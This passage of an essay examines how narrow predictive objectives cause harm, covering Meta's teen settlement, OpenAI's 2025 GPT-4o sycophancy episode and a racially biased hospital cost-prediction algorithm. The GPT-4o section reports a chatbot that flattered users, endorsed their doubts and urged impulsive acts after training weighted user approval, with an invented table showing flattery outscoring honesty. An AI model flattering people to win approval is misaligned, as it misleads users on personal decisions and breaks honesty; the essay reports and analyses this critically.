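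The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which show what the states thought they could change. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and six in the morning, which only a parent can lift. Meta must hide like counts from them, stop notifications during school hours and offer them the option of a feed that isn't personalised. Apart from that option, the terms limit how long a teenager is exposed to the ranking each day without changing its objective. This is sensible, because a regulator can't easily tell which hours of use a particular teenager would regret.

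### Chatbots trained on approval

Most chatbots owe their manners to a narrow predictor. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a *reward model* to forecast which one a person will prefer. A common version gives each answer a score r and predicts that

P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. This choice is the only human action it predicts. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores, and this training procedure is the optimiser. The method often works well because people tend to prefer correct and useful answers, but they also like to be told they are right.

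OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in which the company gave users' approval more influence. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, changed the chatbot's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

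The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. During training, the chatbot writes replies that no user has seen, so this reward presumably depends on predicting how users would react. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

In an illustration with invented numbers, someone tells the chatbot they plan to leave a steady job for a doubtful business, and training compares two possible replies.

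| Reply | Main reward | Forecast approval | Total with no weight on approval | Total with half the weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The main reward is still higher for the honest reply in the last column, and the approval forecast may be perfectly accurate. But the flattering reply gets the higher combined score once approval has more than a third of the weight.

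OpenAI had checks that could have caught the problem, but its standard tests didn't measure sycophancy. Its trial with a small number of users relied on their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the chatbot. People who enjoy flattery will rate it highly, so a trial like this can miss the same problem as the new reward. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI chose the users' approval over their impressions and released the update.

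The reward for approval did not measure whether a reply was good for the person, although OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy and GPT-4o could probably have explained why praising a reckless plan is unwise. Like the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, a model can know a good deal about human welfare and still behave badly if training rewards something much cruder.

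It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whom *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Han and colleagues' experiment with hearts at Meta gives clearer evidence, because they varied the weight on approval and found that the version with the most weight was less helpful and less safe.

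OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many people were harmed in those few days. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if users seemed to like the model. It also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. In 2026, several American states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged users' delusions. Even if courts accept these allegations, linking the harm to a reward for user approval would require evidence about how OpenAI trained the models involved.

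### Forecasting cost in place of need

A predictor can also do harm without influencing anyone's choices. American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

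The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance records, including diagnoses, treatments and medicines but not race, to forecast the cost of their care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of forecasts automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital sent the names of the rest of the top 45% to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white ones. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe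 diabetes, so the way doctors recorded diagnoses doesn't fully explain the difference.

Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap was $1,801 a year. Poorer patients may find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. An accurate forecast of cost reflects these differences, so it will tend to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, and making it more accurate would not help. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally ill patients had had equal chances, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%.

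They then trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of records, changing only what each one predicted. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Algorithm forecasts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
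| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was best at predicting its own target, and all three did reasonably well on the others. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first algorithm to the last, even though a comparison of their general accuracy might have shown little difference.

The diagnoses that the original algorithm received therefore already contained information about people's needs, but this information went unused. Everyone involved also knew that the programme existed to help sick people. The manufacturer's choice of cost as the target was understandable, because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers have good data on costs, and reducing costs was one of the programme's aims. Choosing the target meant making a normative assumption about who deserves help, although it probably looked like a technical decision.

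Doctors corrected only a little of the error. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking the people predicted to be sickest within each group of similar scores would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer began working together, without payment, on a better version that the manufacturer could use in future.

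The case is only partly an example of narrow prediction. A click is a single act by one person, whereas a patient's cost depends on the course of the disease as well as on several people's decisions, such as whether the patient seeks help and what the doctor orders. Nobody used the forecast to steer patients. The study also measured who would get extra help, not how much worse people fared without it. It does provide unusually complete evidence that an accurate and well-calibrated forecast can disadvantage people when the quantity it predicts is used as a proxy for something they need.

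### Predictors and the businesses around them

The health study is convincing about causes because the researchers had the algorithm's inputs, forecasts and target, and could change the target while keeping everything else the same. Evidence from the other systems is less clear about causes. The Twitter audit isolates the effect of the ranking but measures only immediate reactions. OpenAI changed several parts of its training at once and then reversed them all at once. Meta's recommendations reached teenagers along with notifications, like counts and infinite scroll, and its managers decided how to use all of these features.

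Those decisions might have caused harm without any machine learning. Ortutay and Chan report that Béjar explained Meta's priorities by saying the company earns nothing from people who put its product down. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* mentions Daniel Hillis's comparison of uncontrollable AI systems to companies that maximise profit at humanity's expense, such as fossil fuel companies. A firm that makes money from attention would try to hold it even without forecasts, as television channels did with cliffhangers. Prediction lets the firm do this separately for each person at little cost. The court documents don't show how much of the damage would remain if Meta had run the same business without predictive systems.

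People chose the goals that these systems pursued, which were user approval for ChatGPT and predicted cost for the health company's system. Both systems did well by those measures, though no one at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to praise reckless plans and no one at the health company set out to give sick Black patients less help. Russell's claim that click-maximising systems learn to make people more predictable comes closer to describing a goal that a system acquired itself. The audit could not test this claim because it covered each feed at only one point in time. A platform could test it by randomly assigning users to different rankings for a year and then using the same predictor to check whose clicks had become easier to forecast.
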